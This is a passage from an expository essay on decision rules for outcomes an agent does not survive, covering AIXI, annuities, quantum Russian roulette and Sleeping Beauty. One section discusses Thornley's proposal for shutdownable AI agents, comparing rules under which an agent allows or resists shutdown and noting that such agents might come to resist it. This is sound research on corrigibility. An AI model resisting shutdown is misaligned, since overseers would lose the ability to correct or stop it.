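This applies only to risks that the agent has taken. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay where it is, which is perfectly safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certainly fatal. The agent never jumps, so it gets no evidence about whether jumping would have been safe. It becomes sure that it will go on living, but it can still believe that the cliff would kill it.

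### A perilous environment

The missing probability, or semimeasure loss, may mean only that some of the programs in the agent's average have stopped making predictions, not that the agent might die. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to give AIXI utility functions other than a sum of rewards, so they had to decide what a history is worth if it breaks off. They know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match a real chance of death.

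The standard calculation can be illustrated with an environment called "perilous". At each step the agent chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. Action 1 is safe, but action 2 has a ½ chance of ending the agent's life before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, so later rewards count for less, and the weights add up to 1.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets a total of exactly 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward at step t only if it has survived t risks, which has a probability of 2⁻ᵗ. Under the zero rule, its expected total is

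Σ_t 2⁻ᵗ × 2⁻ᵗ × 2 = 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔

The safe policy is better. In a single step, a 50% chance of 2 has the same expected value as a certain 1, so action 2 gains nothing immediately and halves the agent's chance of surviving.

If we rescale the probabilities at each step so that the agent always survives, it receives 2 every time, for a total of 2, and the risky policy has the higher value. We have to rescale step by step here too, because an agent that always takes action 2 is certain to die eventually.

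Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. If half of the probability is missing after some history, the agent may spread that half over the possible continuations in any way. Each way gives an ordinary probability distribution, and the agent values a policy by the distribution under which the policy does worst. The resulting average is called a Choquet integral. A lemma in the paper shows that when utilities aren't negative, the agent can compute it simply by filling in the continuation with the lowest utility wherever a history breaks off.

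In the perilous environment the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. An agent that always takes action 2 has a 2⁻ᵗ chance of reaching step t − 1 and then breaking off at step t. By then it has collected 2 × (1 − 2^−(t−1)). The worst continuation adds 2^−(t−1), for a total of 2 − 2^−(t−1). Averaging over all the points at which the history might break off gives

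Σ_t 2⁻ᵗ × (2 − 2^−(t−1)) = 2 − ⅔ = 4/3

Wyeth and Hutter state only that the value is above ⅔, but we can find the exact figure by adding up the expected rewards step by step. At step t the agent gets 2 with probability 2⁻ᵗ and 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is 1 + 2⁻ᵗ. Multiplying this by the weight 2⁻ᵗ and summing over all steps gives 1 + ⅓.

The figure of 4/3 depends on which continuations the agent considers. The method allows any sequence of 1s and 2s, including those with a reward of 1 at a step where this agent would have taken action 2. If the agent considered only continuations that fit both its policy and the rule that rewards match actions, every continuation would give a reward of 2, so the risky policy would be worth 2.

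Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses the dangerous policy because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, the same as the safe policy. Taking action 2 can therefore never leave the agent with less. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would give 0 at every step, and the value would fall back to ⅔. Wyeth and Hutter prove that whenever 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst case of ignorance gives the same value as the standard formula.

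The perilous environment also shows the effect of shifting rewards by a constant. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives a reward of 1.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy | Safe policy, with 1 subtracted from rewards | Risky policy, with 1 subtracted from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero rule | 1 | ⅔ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Rescaling at each step | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
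| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | ⅓ |

The agent's choice changes only under the zero rule. With rescaling or ignorance, the agent always averages over probabilities that add up to 1, so the constant lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. An agent that assumed the worst about missing probability would also have no reason to seek death if its rewards were negative, because it would bring the total to 1 by assigning the missing probability to the most negative rewards possible.

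Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They note that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and they leave open whether there is a well-founded way to rescale. Their firmest argument is about computation. When utilities aren't negative and satisfy some technical conditions, a program can approach the worst-case value from below, which isn't generally possible for the standard value once some rewards are negative. This is convenient for the theory of ideal agents but has no bearing on how bad it is to die.

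### Annuities and life insurance

People make choices like these when they save for old age. An annuity pays its owner an income for as long as she lives, and life insurance pays out only when she dies. Suppose a retiree has $100 and an 80% chance of living through the next year. She can keep the money as cash, buy an annuity or buy life insurance. We ignore interest and assume that both contracts are fair, meaning the insurer expects to pay out exactly what it takes in.

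| Choice | If she lives | If she dies | Expected money for her or her heirs | Expected money for her to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $100 | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Annuity | $125 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Life insurance | $0 | $500 | $100 | $0 |

The fourth column is like existing value and the fifth is like experienced value under the zero rule. If she cares only about money she can spend, she should buy the annuity. If a dollar for her heirs is worth as much to her as a dollar of her own, the three choices are equally good. She could also put $80 in the annuity and $20 in life insurance, which would pay $100 whether she lives or dies, the same as cash.

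*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) analyzed this choice over a whole lifetime. Milevsky credits Yaari with bringing annuities into the standard economic model of saving (*My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*). Yaari's most-quoted result is that people who don't want to leave a bequest should put all their wealth into annuities. For everyone else, the best mix of annuities and ordinary investments depends on how much they value leaving money compared with spending it.

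The first part of this result rests on the zero rule. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* gives a version of Yaari's model in which lifetime utility is the sum

U = Σ_i q_i × u(c_i)

where q_i is the probability of being alive in period i and u(c_i) is the utility of consuming c_i in that period. This is the same as adding up the utility of each possible life until the person dies and then averaging over the possible dates of death. Take someone who is sure to live through one period and has an 80% chance of living through a second, with a utility of 5 in each. The average over lives is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, and the formula gives 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, notes that most economic models of saving under uncertain survival take this approach, usually with a further discount for impatience.

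The zero rule doesn't settle how to average over long and short lives. Bommier proposes an alternative in which a person adds up the utility of a whole life, then applies a curve that makes each extra unit matter less. Suppose the total is 4 if she dies early and 16 if she dies late, with equal chances. The plain average is 10. If the curve is a square root, the average is (2 + 4)/2 = 3, the same as the square root of a certain total of 9. She would therefore give up to 1 unit of her expected total to avoid the risk of a short, poor life, even though the years after her death still count for nothing.

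Economists have also run into the problem of the zero point. In one widely used utility function, someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 gets a utility of −1/c from consuming c, which is negative at every level of consumption. If death has a utility of 0, then death is better than any life. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm (2021), in *Value of Life and Annuity Demand*, point out that the standard model of saving usually ignores this. The omission doesn't affect which savings plan is best, because the person can't change her chance of survival, so a constant added for being alive would raise the utility of every plan by the same amount. But in models where people can spend money on their health, leaving out the constant would lead them to deliberately shorten their lives. Researchers therefore often add one large enough to make life preferable to death.

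### Why so few people buy annuities

Few retirees put any of their wealth into annuities, which economists call the annuity puzzle. One explanation is that people care about what happens to their money after they die, so they don't follow the zero rule. Suppose the retiree's insurer charges 10%, so that the annuity pays $112.50 if she lives, or $90 on average. If she cares only about her own spending, the annuity is still better than cash, which gives her $80 on average. But if a dollar left to her heirs is worth b to her, cash is worth 80 + 20b, which is more than 90 once b is above ½, so a moderate wish to leave money can be enough to make the annuity a bad purchase.

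Lockwood (2012), in *Bequest Motives and the Annuity Puzzle*, reached a similar conclusion in a fuller model. He found that people with a plausible wish to leave a bequest are likely to be better off buying no annuities at the prices actually available, whereas earlier researchers had mostly thought such people should still put part of their wealth into them. In an earlier draft, Lockwood (2009) explained that much depends on how people value accidental bequests. Someone who keeps a reserve in case she lives to 100 will probably leave a large sum if she dies at 80, but she won't leave that sum if she has spent the reserve on an annuity.

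Low demand for annuities has many other possible explanations, and several are consistent with caring about nothing after death. Pashchenko and Porapakkarm list high medical costs, impatience, and public pensions that already provide an income for life, among others. Their own explanation starts from the idea that people enjoy being alive, apart from anything they consume. An annuity pays its owner if she lives, which is already the better outcome, and leaves her with less if she dies. This deters people who dislike risk more than they dislike uneven consumption over time. In a simulation of American retirees, this effect removed almost all demand for annuities, even when the retirees placed a fairly low value on life.

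Yaari suggested a simpler reason to Milevsky. People know that their tastes may change, and an annuity makes it hard to adjust if they later want to spend more or leave more to their heirs. Other economists blame psychological biases.

The direct evidence on bequests is mixed. *What matters in the annuitization decision?* cites several empirical studies that mostly found no average effect of a bequest motive on whether people buy annuities, though it may matter for the wealthy. *How Deep is the Annuity Market Participation Puzzle?* reports that people in the UK were less likely to buy an annuity if they might want to provide for a surviving spouse. It also finds that a model with reasonable preferences predicts demand about as low as actual demand. If so, we don't need an unusual theory of what people value to explain the low demand.

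The size of people's estates is no better a guide, because a person who followed the zero rule perfectly could still leave an estate. As *Is the selfish life-cycle model more applicable in Japan* explains, even selfish people leave accidental bequests because they don't know when they will die. Some also promise money to their children in return for care.

Life insurance is stronger evidence, because a policy that pays only on death is worth nothing to someone who counts only what she will experience. According to *How Strong are Bequest Motives?*, higher benefits from Social Security, the US public pension, lead elderly Americans to hold more life insurance and fewer private annuities. Social Security works like an annuity that people can't refuse. Buying life insurance partly cancels it by turning some of that income into a payment at death, so the pattern suggests that a typical household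 wants to keep some wealth to pass on.

But even someone who buys life insurance may be counting experiences, her heirs' as well as her own, like the agent that sent its paperclips to the museum. The heirs will enjoy what the money buys, so buying the insurance doesn't make her an object-counting agent.

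## Whether to leave out the outcomes the agent does not survive

If the retiree followed the survival-conditional rule, she would drop the outcomes she doesn't live through and rescale the probabilities of the rest. A fair annuity bought with $100 pays $125 if she has an 80% chance of living through the year, and $1,000 if she has a 10% chance. The rule values the annuities at those amounts, so she would prefer a 10% chance of living to an 80% chance. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion about annuities. The best-known defense of the rule comes from quantum mechanics, where some physicists and philosophers have argued that a person facing a certain kind of lethal gamble should expect to live.

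### Branches and quantum Russian roulette

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two states, such as "spin up" and "spin down", but anyone who measures it finds only one of them. According to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both results occur. The world divides into branches, and one version of the observer sees "up" while another sees "down". Each branch has a weight, which physicists calculate by squaring the size of a number called its amplitude (the Born rule). The weights add up to 1, and supporters of the interpretation use them as probabilities.

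In quantum Russian roulette, a measurement of this kind controls a gun aimed at the experimenter. "Up" produces a harmless click and "down" fires the gun. Ćirković, in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?*, credits the physicist Euan Squires with first writing about the idea, in 1986, and says it received proper attention only after a 1998 paper by the cosmologist Max Tegmark. An assistant watching should give the experimenter an even chance of dying. People disagree about what the experimenter himself should expect, because he survives in only one of the two branches. "Quantum immortality" extends the idea to every danger, since a person nearly always survives in some branch, however small its weight.

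### One bet at two prices

A player bets on two fair quantum flips. She gets nothing if both come up 0 and $100 if both come up 1. If the flips differ, she dies instantly. Each of the four results has a weight of ¼.

The zero rule keeps the fatal branches and gives them no value, so the bet is worth ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 100 + ½ × 0 = $25. Under the survival-conditional rule, it is worth (¼ × 0 + ¼ × 100) / (¼ + ¼) = $50.

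The price under the survival-conditional rule doesn't depend on how dangerous the bet is. If each of the two surviving results had a weight of only 0.001, that price would still be $50, while the price under the zero rule would be 10 cents.

Even $25 is far too high for most people, because that figure leaves out everything else the player has to live for. Suppose she also has $1,000, which she can spend only if she is alive. Under the zero rule, refusing the bet is worth $1,000, but playing it for free is worth ½ × 1,000 + 25 = $525. Under the survival-conditional rule, playing for free is worth $1,050, so she plays.

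### The argument for expecting to survive

Squires reasoned that nobody can observe their own instant death, so the player can observe only survival, and its subjective probability is 1. Tegmark argued similarly that there is exactly one observer before and after the trigger is pulled, so the experimenter should be certain of hearing a click. He added that the event has to be truly quantum and that death has to come before the person can notice what has happened. He did not accept quantum immortality, because dying is usually a gradual loss of awareness.

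The philosopher Peter J. Lewis applied the argument to decisions in 2000. In his example, someone is invited to join Schrödinger's cat in its box for an hour, with a 50% chance that poison will fill the box. If she refuses, she risks an unpleasant but nonfatal punishment. On the many-minds theory, a close relative of many worlds, people should weigh results by how they affect their successors, the later versions of themselves. If she gets in the box, her only successor comes out unharmed, so it seems that she should get in. Lewis held that when an observer has successors in only some of the branches, we should rescale the weights of those branches to add up to 1. He thought the advice to get in the box was absurd and counted it against the theory.

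### Papineau's reply

Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, argues that the theory does not advise getting in the box. Believers can weigh good and bad results whether or not they will have a successor to experience them. If they do, they choose as everyone else does and stay out of the box. Papineau considers three possible reasons to count only the results that a successor would experience.

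One argument for leaving these outcomes out is that only experiences have value, so an outcome without any should drop out of the calculation. Papineau replies that a person can sensibly care whether her secret garden flourishes after her death, even if nobody will ever see it. He adds that if an outcome is valuable because it contains my future experiences, an outcome without them is worth less. This second reply works even against someone who values only experiences, because including an outcome worth zero lowers the average. Ćirković objects that Papineau's reply is rather ad hoc because it effectively gives the dead state a negative utility, but a utility of zero is enough to bring the price of the bet down to $25.

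Another possible reason to leave out the fatal outcomes is Lewis's claim that the agent should be sure beforehand that she will survive. A survivor should be sure afterwards that she survived, but Papineau sees no reason why she should have been sure beforehand, when the fatal branch still had a weight of ½.

The last possibility is that the fatal branch doesn't exist. On some versions of the theory, the world divides into definite branches only where minds experience it. Papineau accepts that the survival-conditional rule would then follow. But many versions allow branches without minds, and Lewis meant his argument to apply to those too. A theory without such branches would also imply that there is no danger in an action that would probably destroy all sentient life.

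### What killing the loser adds

Jeff Kaufman's *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012) describes a lottery in which two strangers put equal stakes into a pot, a quantum event determines which of them a machine kills, and the survivor takes the pot. Kaufman compares this with an otherwise identical lottery in which the loser lives. If each player has $100 and stakes $40, the winner ends up with $140 and the loser with $60.

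| Lottery | Survival-conditional rule | Zero rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loser lives | ½ × 140 + ½ × 60 = 100 | ½ × 140 + ½ × 60 = 100 |
| Loser dies | 140 | ½ × 140 + ½ × 0 = 70 |

The winner has the same money and the same branch weight in both lotteries. Under the survival-conditional rule, the machine adds $40 to the value of the lottery only by taking the loser out of the average. Kaufman says the choice should depend almost entirely on whether a player who lost the money would rather be dead. He finds the same confusion in average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average well-being instead of the total and so can favor removing people who are worse off than average.

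Christian Szegedy proposed a version with sixteen players, in which the winner becomes $750,000 richer. *MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, a reply on LessWrong, traces its appeal to an intuition that exactly one successor at each branching is "really me". On this view, if my experience must continue, it has to continue as the winner's, and the losers are only copies that I never experience being. The post rejects this intuition because the process that makes someone feel like "I" can be duplicated with no difference between the copies.

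Two comments on the post raise practical problems. In one, a quantum coin flip at 8:00 determines whether water starts to fill a locked room. If it does, the person inside is waist-deep at 8:03 and drowns before the door opens at 8:15. At 7:59, the probability she should give to standing in water at 8:03 is ½ if we keep every branch in which she is alive at 8:03, but zero if we keep only those in which she is alive at 8:15. The rule therefore has to include a time at which the agent must be alive for a branch to count, and the argument for the rule doesn't specify one.

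The other comment is about machines that sometimes injure a loser without killing him. If this happens to a fraction ε of the losers in the game with sixteen players, a player wins in 1/(1 + 15ε) of the branches he survives. The commenter found this reassuring, because the share approaches 1 as ε gets smaller. But dropping the fatal branches makes every other way of losing more likely. With ε at 1%, a player who follows the rule should expect a 13% chance of injury, compared with under 1% if we keep those branches.

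### The amount of consciousness

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, argues that the rule confuses a probability with an amount. He calls the amount of consciousness its measure. If all minds are alike, the measure is the number of minds. In the many-worlds interpretation, he takes it to be proportional to branch weight. His "effective probability" of an outcome is the measure of consciousness that experiences the outcome, divided by the total measure.

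The player's measure is 1 before our bet. Afterwards, the player sees $100 with measure ¼ and $0 with measure ¼, so the total has fallen to ½. The effective probability of seeing $100 is therefore ¼ divided by ½, or ½. It is higher than ¼ only because the total has fallen. When nobody dies, the total stays constant, so the effective probability of an outcome and its measure rise and fall together, and people rarely have to distinguish them.

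Mallah's formula for total utility multiplies each person's measure m in each branch by q, the quality of that person's life there, and adds up the results:

U = Σ_i Σ_p m(i,p) × q(i,p)

Here i indexes branches and p indexes people. If we measure quality of life in dollars, the bet is worth ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 0 = 25, the same as under the zero rule.

To show that the lost measure matters, Mallah imagines that the losing copies take several minutes to die. In that case, playing is obviously a bad idea. The survivors gain nothing when those copies die, and they are physically identical to the survivors in the version where death is instant, so the end result of the instant version is no better. A defender of the rule could answer that the slow version is worse only because of the minutes of suffering. The example persuades only those who already think that the losers also lose the rest of their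 lives.

Mallah has a stronger argument against Paul Tappenden, who had defended the rule against Papineau by claiming that a person's expectations need not follow branch weights when they might die. Mallah thinks this would require the consciousness in the surviving branch to increase when someone dies in another branch, even though nothing physical had changed in the surviving one. And if that branch alone held as much consciousness as there was before the measurement, a harmless measurement, such as one of a particle's spin, would double the total.

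He also argues against quantum immortality. If our lives went on forever, nearly all of our experience would come after a normal lifespan, so finding ourselves at ordinary ages would be a remarkable coincidence.

Mallah concedes that a utility function can't be correct or incorrect. Someone could knowingly care about the average quality of her surviving experience and not at all about its amount, or measure. From his discussions with advocates of quantum suicide, he concluded that none of them did, and that they wanted more measure but had not realized that quantum suicide would reduce it. He considers the mistake dangerous because some people in those discussions had thought about acting on it.

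### The case for discarding the fatal branches

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the rule against most of these objections. It calls people who accept the rule "immortalists" and those who reject it "mortalists". It argues mainly against mortalists such as Sean Carroll and David Wallace, who believe in many worlds and want to add as little as possible to the physics.

The paper agrees that an immortalist shouldn't rely on the claim that only experiences matter. She can care about her garden and her grieving family in every branch. She leaves out the fatal branches only when she adds up the value of her own experiences.

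The paper then distinguishes two meanings of "What should I expect?" The first is what will happen, and under the Born rule the answer is that the player dies in half of the total weight. The second is which future she should expect to find herself in. That question assumes that she has a successor, so branches without one are irrelevant to it. The immortalist therefore discards those branches rather than giving them a value of zero. The paper compares this to someone wondering what sort of home she could give a child if she had one. Where she would live if she remained childless is irrelevant to that question.

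Papineau's point about probability also looks weaker from this position. He said the player should match her expectations to the objective 50% chance of death, but in the many-worlds interpretation every outcome happens, so there is no such chance. There are only branch weights, and the dispute is about how to use them. Wallace and David Deutsch have tried to prove that a rational agent must use the weights as probabilities. According to the paper, the proof takes for granted which outcomes the agent cares about, so it can't show that she must care about branches without her. Wallace doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against immortalism. A mortalist could add a principle that rational people value all branches, but this would add a fact about value to the physics, which is what these mortalists want to avoid.

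The analogy with the child doesn't fully support the paper's argument. A parent can ask what home she would provide if she had a child, but she can't decide whether to have one from the answer alone. Similarly, the player can reasonably ask what her successors will experience, but she is also choosing how much of the total weight will contain a successor. An answer that assumes there is one leaves out part of what she is deciding. She may not care about that part, as the paper insists, but then the case for leaving it out rests entirely on her indifference.

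The paper accepts that there may be no fact of the matter and considers which attitude people could live with. It describes a future powered by a new kind of fusion reactor. After the reactors have run for twenty years, physicists discover that the reactors should have been constantly destroying the world, killing everyone instantly and without warning. After some debate, scientists agree that humanity survives only in rare branches, and the public gradually accepts this. Carroll holds that sudden oblivion is bad in itself and that a surviving version of you does not compensate the versions that die, so on his view people should be terrified. The paper predicts that they would calm down and that most would eventually become immortalists.

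They would probably calm down, but their calm would be weak evidence for the rule. Only survivors can form an opinion, and surviving tends to make agents confident whether or not they are safe, as it did for AIXI. A mortalist could also stop feeling afraid and still vote to close the reactors.

A separate dispute is whether surviving many rounds would be evidence for many worlds. Papineau argues that it would not, because the survivor learns that she in particular survived, and many worlds makes that no more likely. The paper replies that this relies on a personal essence beyond the physical and psychological facts, and that the same reasoning would rule out using a multiverse to explain why our universe is suited to life, an explanation Papineau has indicated he finds viable. Mallah agrees with Papineau about the game. If 200 people out of 10 billion play once, about 100 survive in a single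 world too, so meeting a survivor, or being one, is not evidence for many worlds. But Mallah argues that the universe is a different case because, without a multiverse, there would probably have been no observers at all.

### Whether an ordinary coin would do

Both prices of the bet would stay the same if an ordinary coin decided it, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether ¼ is a branch weight or a chance. A defender of the rule therefore has to explain why branching makes a difference. Papineau and Wallace both object that if we ignore death because nobody experiences it, we should ignore it in a single world too, and nobody thinks we should. Immortalists answer that an ordinary coin may leave no successor, whereas quantum branching always leaves one, so a person's psychological life continues unbroken.

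But successors don't require quantum mechanics. Mallah describes a classical universe so large that it contains many planets just like Earth, with duplicates of every person on it. If all the duplicates play Russian roulette with ordinary revolvers, half of them survive, with the same memories as the ones who died. If psychological continuity is all that matters, these survivors seem to be successors of the dead players, and the rule would recommend playing in any sufficiently large universe. An immortalist could require a causal link between a person and her successor, but would then need to explain why the link matters.

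Ćirković thinks the puzzle comes from confusing two claims. "The experimenter will survive in at least one branch" has a probability of 1, while "the spin is up in this branch" has a probability of ½. Both probabilities are correct if a person exists in every branch that follows from him. But this doesn't tell us how to value the bet. The player is also certain to win $100 in at least one branch and nothing in at least one other. The bet can't be worth both $100 and $0, so we still need the branch weights.

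Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, notes that ordinary decision theory doesn't require the agent to survive. People on their deathbeds choose between futures they will never see. But he thinks branching could matter, because it makes all of the possible futures real and so gives people something new to care about. A believer in many worlds might treat her future selves as a group and ask what is fair to them. She might accept fewer of them in exchange for better lives, as in quantum Russian roulette. Or she might refuse to let any of them fall below some minimum just so the others can gain modestly, which would count against playing. Price considers both attitudes reasonable. If he is right, someone who believes in many worlds may reasonably play, but the belief gives her no reason to unless she already has preferences that favor it.

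### Mixing in a third option

The survival-conditional rule also violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and this problem doesn't depend on physics. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers X to Y should also prefer a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z. For example, if a coin toss gives Z on tails under both plans, Z shouldn't affect whether the agent prefers X or Y on heads.

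The rule prefers X, the earlier 0.4 chance of surviving with 10 paperclips, to Y, a sure 6. Now mix each of them half and half with Z, a sure survival with no paperclips:

Y mixed with Z: ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3

X mixed with Z: (0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 2.86

The order has reversed because X kills the agent 60% of the time. The agent's total probability of surviving is 0.7, of which X contributes only 0.2 and the worthless Z contributes 0.5. With this Z, the order reverses whenever the chance of getting X or Y is below 5/9.

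The zero rule never reverses its ranking in this way. It values X at 4 and Y at 6, and their mixtures with Z at 2 and 3. Mixing in Z lowers the survival-conditional rule's implicit value for death from 10 to 2.86, but an expected-utility maximizer has to give the same outcome the same utility in every option.

An agent that breaks independence can lose paperclips for nothing. Suppose ours holds the mixture with X and can give up 0.1 paperclips to switch to the mixture with Y. It switches, since 2.9 is more than 2.86. If the coin then lands on heads, it prefers X to Y again and will give up more paperclips to switch back. It ends up with the option it started with, but has given up paperclips twice. It could avoid this by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it, even though it will want to change its mind.

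Another way to avoid the reversal is to rescale at each step. The agent is certain to survive the coin toss, and then values X at 10 if it gets heads, so the mixture is worth ½ × 10 = 5. But if a single random event produced the same results with the same probabilities, the mixture would be worth 2.86. The agent's choice would then depend on whether its risks came together or one after another.

### Ignoring the probabilities of different lifespans

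Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a different way to build artificial agents that ignore their chances of survival, so that they don't resist when people want to shut them down. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent can prefer one life to another of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are, so in practice it chooses between them at random.

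A deployed agent rarely gets to choose its lifespan for certain. Thornley argues that a competent agent gives every possible length at least a small probability under every option. From POST and some further conditions, he derives a rule called Neutrality+. The agent works out the expected utility of an option given each possible length, then adds up the results without multiplying them by the probability of each length. For two possible lengths, the three approaches compare as follows, where u is the expected utility of an option given a short or a long life, and p is the option's probability of each:

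Ordinary expected utility: p(short) × u(short) + p(long) × u(long)

Neutrality+: u(short) + u(long)

Survival-conditional rule: u(long)

Neutrality+ leaves out the probability of an early shutdown but still counts what the agent achieves before it. The survival-conditional rule leaves out both. In Thornley's proposal, the designer can also give some lifespans more weight than others, as long as the weights are the same for every option. The agent then behaves as though each lifespan had a fixed probability, whatever it did, whereas an agent that conditions on survival behaves as though it were certain to survive.

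The table compares the rules in four cases, three of which Thornley describes. The other is a choice between early and late production, where both options have a 90% chance of shutdown after the first step. Producing early makes 5 paperclips at the first step, while producing late makes 7 at the second. The numbers in the table are the values of the two options, in order.

| Options | Ordinary expected utility | Neutrality+ | Survival-conditional rule |
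|---|---|---|---|
| Allow or resist shutdown | 1.2 or 1.8: resist | 4 or 2: allow | 3 or 2: allow |
| Work or steal | 100 or 3: work | 102 or 104: steal | 101 or 102: steal |
| Produce early or late | 5 or 0.7: early | 10 or 7: early | 5 or 7: late |
| Cross a busy road or wait | 2 or 3: wait | 2 or 3: wait | 4 or 3: cross |

In the first case, resisting costs the agent a paperclip but raises its chance of a second productive step from 10% to 90%. Both unusual rules ignore that gain, so the agent keeps its paperclip and allows the shutdown. Both rules also make the agent reckless, because it will steal to get an extra dollar immediately even though stealing makes it 99% likely to shut down before it can earn another hundred. Thornley admits that this is a drawback, but replies that people can shut down a reckless agent and retrain it, because it won't resist.

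In the third case, only the survival-conditional agent waits for a second step that will probably never happen. Thornley makes the same criticism of earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman, whose agents act as if they were certain they would not be shut down.

The two approaches also differ in the road example. Thornley can define shutdown narrowly, as receiving a particular signal. A car that destroys a robot doesn't send that signal, so the robot still counts the ordinary probability of an accident and waits. The survival-conditional rule drops every outcome that removes the agent, whatever the cause, so a robot following it walks into the traffic.

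Neutral agents also violate independence, for a similar reason. Mixing in a third option changes what the agent can expect given a long life, and the change is larger for an option that rarely leads to a long life. Thornley acknowledges that the threat of losing money in a series of trades might push such agents to change their preferences, and perhaps to start resisting shutdown. He expects this to take them a lot of effort and resources, and thinks they would use whichever method takes the least, which people would probably notice in time to shut them down.

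## Counting when several copies of the agent make the same choice

An option that kills the agent may leave nobody to see the paperclips, while one that copies the agent may leave several agents seeing the same paperclips. An agent that might have copies must decide whether to add together their gains and experiences. It must also take into account that its copies have the same information and will make the same choice. Philosophers usually approach these questions through the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000.

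### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they don't wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday. They never tell her what day it is. Beauty therefore has the same information every time she wakes, so her two awakenings after tails count as copies. What credence should she have in tails when she wakes?

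In Nick Bostrom's incubator version, Beauty does not exist beforehand. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) sets out the two standard answers. Halfers say Beauty's credence in tails should be ½. She knew on Sunday that she would wake up however the coin landed, so waking up gives her no new information about it. She then divides her credence in tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. Thirders, named for the ⅓ they give heads, say her credence in tails should be ⅔. Waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails and on Tuesday after tails all feel the same, and each has a ½ chance of happening. Beauty therefore gives each a credence of ⅓, and two of the three follow tails.

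Counting results over many runs doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on whether we count awakenings or runs. In 1,000 runs, there will be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails. If Beauty always guesses tails, she will be right at about two-thirds of her awakenings but in only about half of the runs.

Each side also has to give up something plausible. It seems right for Beauty's credence in heads to be ½ both when she wakes up and once she learns that it is Monday, but the ordinary rule for updating credences doesn't allow both. A halfer who learns that it is Monday drops the ¼ she gave to Tuesday. That leaves ½ for heads and ¼ for tails, so her credence in heads rises to ⅔.

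Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, suggests one reason the puzzle is so awkward. The classical model of a random experiment arguably assumes an observer who exists before the experiment starts, but here the coin determines how many observers there are.

### What a ticket is worth

Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can pay x for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. She will make the same choice each time. If she buys, she loses x once after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails. If she adds up her gains over awakenings, buying is worth

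½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

so she should pay up to ⅔. If she averages her gains over awakenings instead, buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than ½. Both calculations use only the coin's ordinary probability of ½. The higher price comes from the second ticket she buys after tails.

It is therefore hard to work out Beauty's credence from the price she pays. Causal decision theory tells an agent to consider only what its choice brings about, so at each awakening Beauty ignores the ticket she buys at the other one. Evidential decision theory also considers what the choice is evidence for, so she counts both tickets. A thirder who follows causal decision theory values a ticket at ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × (1 − x) and pays up to ⅔. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory uses the first formula above and also pays up to ⅔. (A thirder who counted both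 tickets would pay ⅘, because she would be counting the second awakening twice.)

Some philosophers have tried to refute the halfers with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Suppose Beauty bets 15 on tails on Sunday and 10 on heads at every awakening, all at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. She loses 5 either way, although a halfer considers each bet fair.

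But this works only against a halfer who follows causal decision theory. Rachael Briggs made the same point about a similar Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory refuses the bet, because she sees that betting on heads at every awakening would either win 10 or lose 20. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers on these grounds, arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable here because it has Beauty reason as if she might choose anything at her other awakening. This seems fair, since she knows she will reason from the same information both times.

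Conitzer (2017) leans toward the thirders in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*. When payoffs add up over awakenings and Beauty follows causal decision theory, a thirder always maximizes her expected total payout, while a halfer sometimes fails to. The result assumes that the total is what matters, so it gives someone who cares about the average no reason to side with the thirders.

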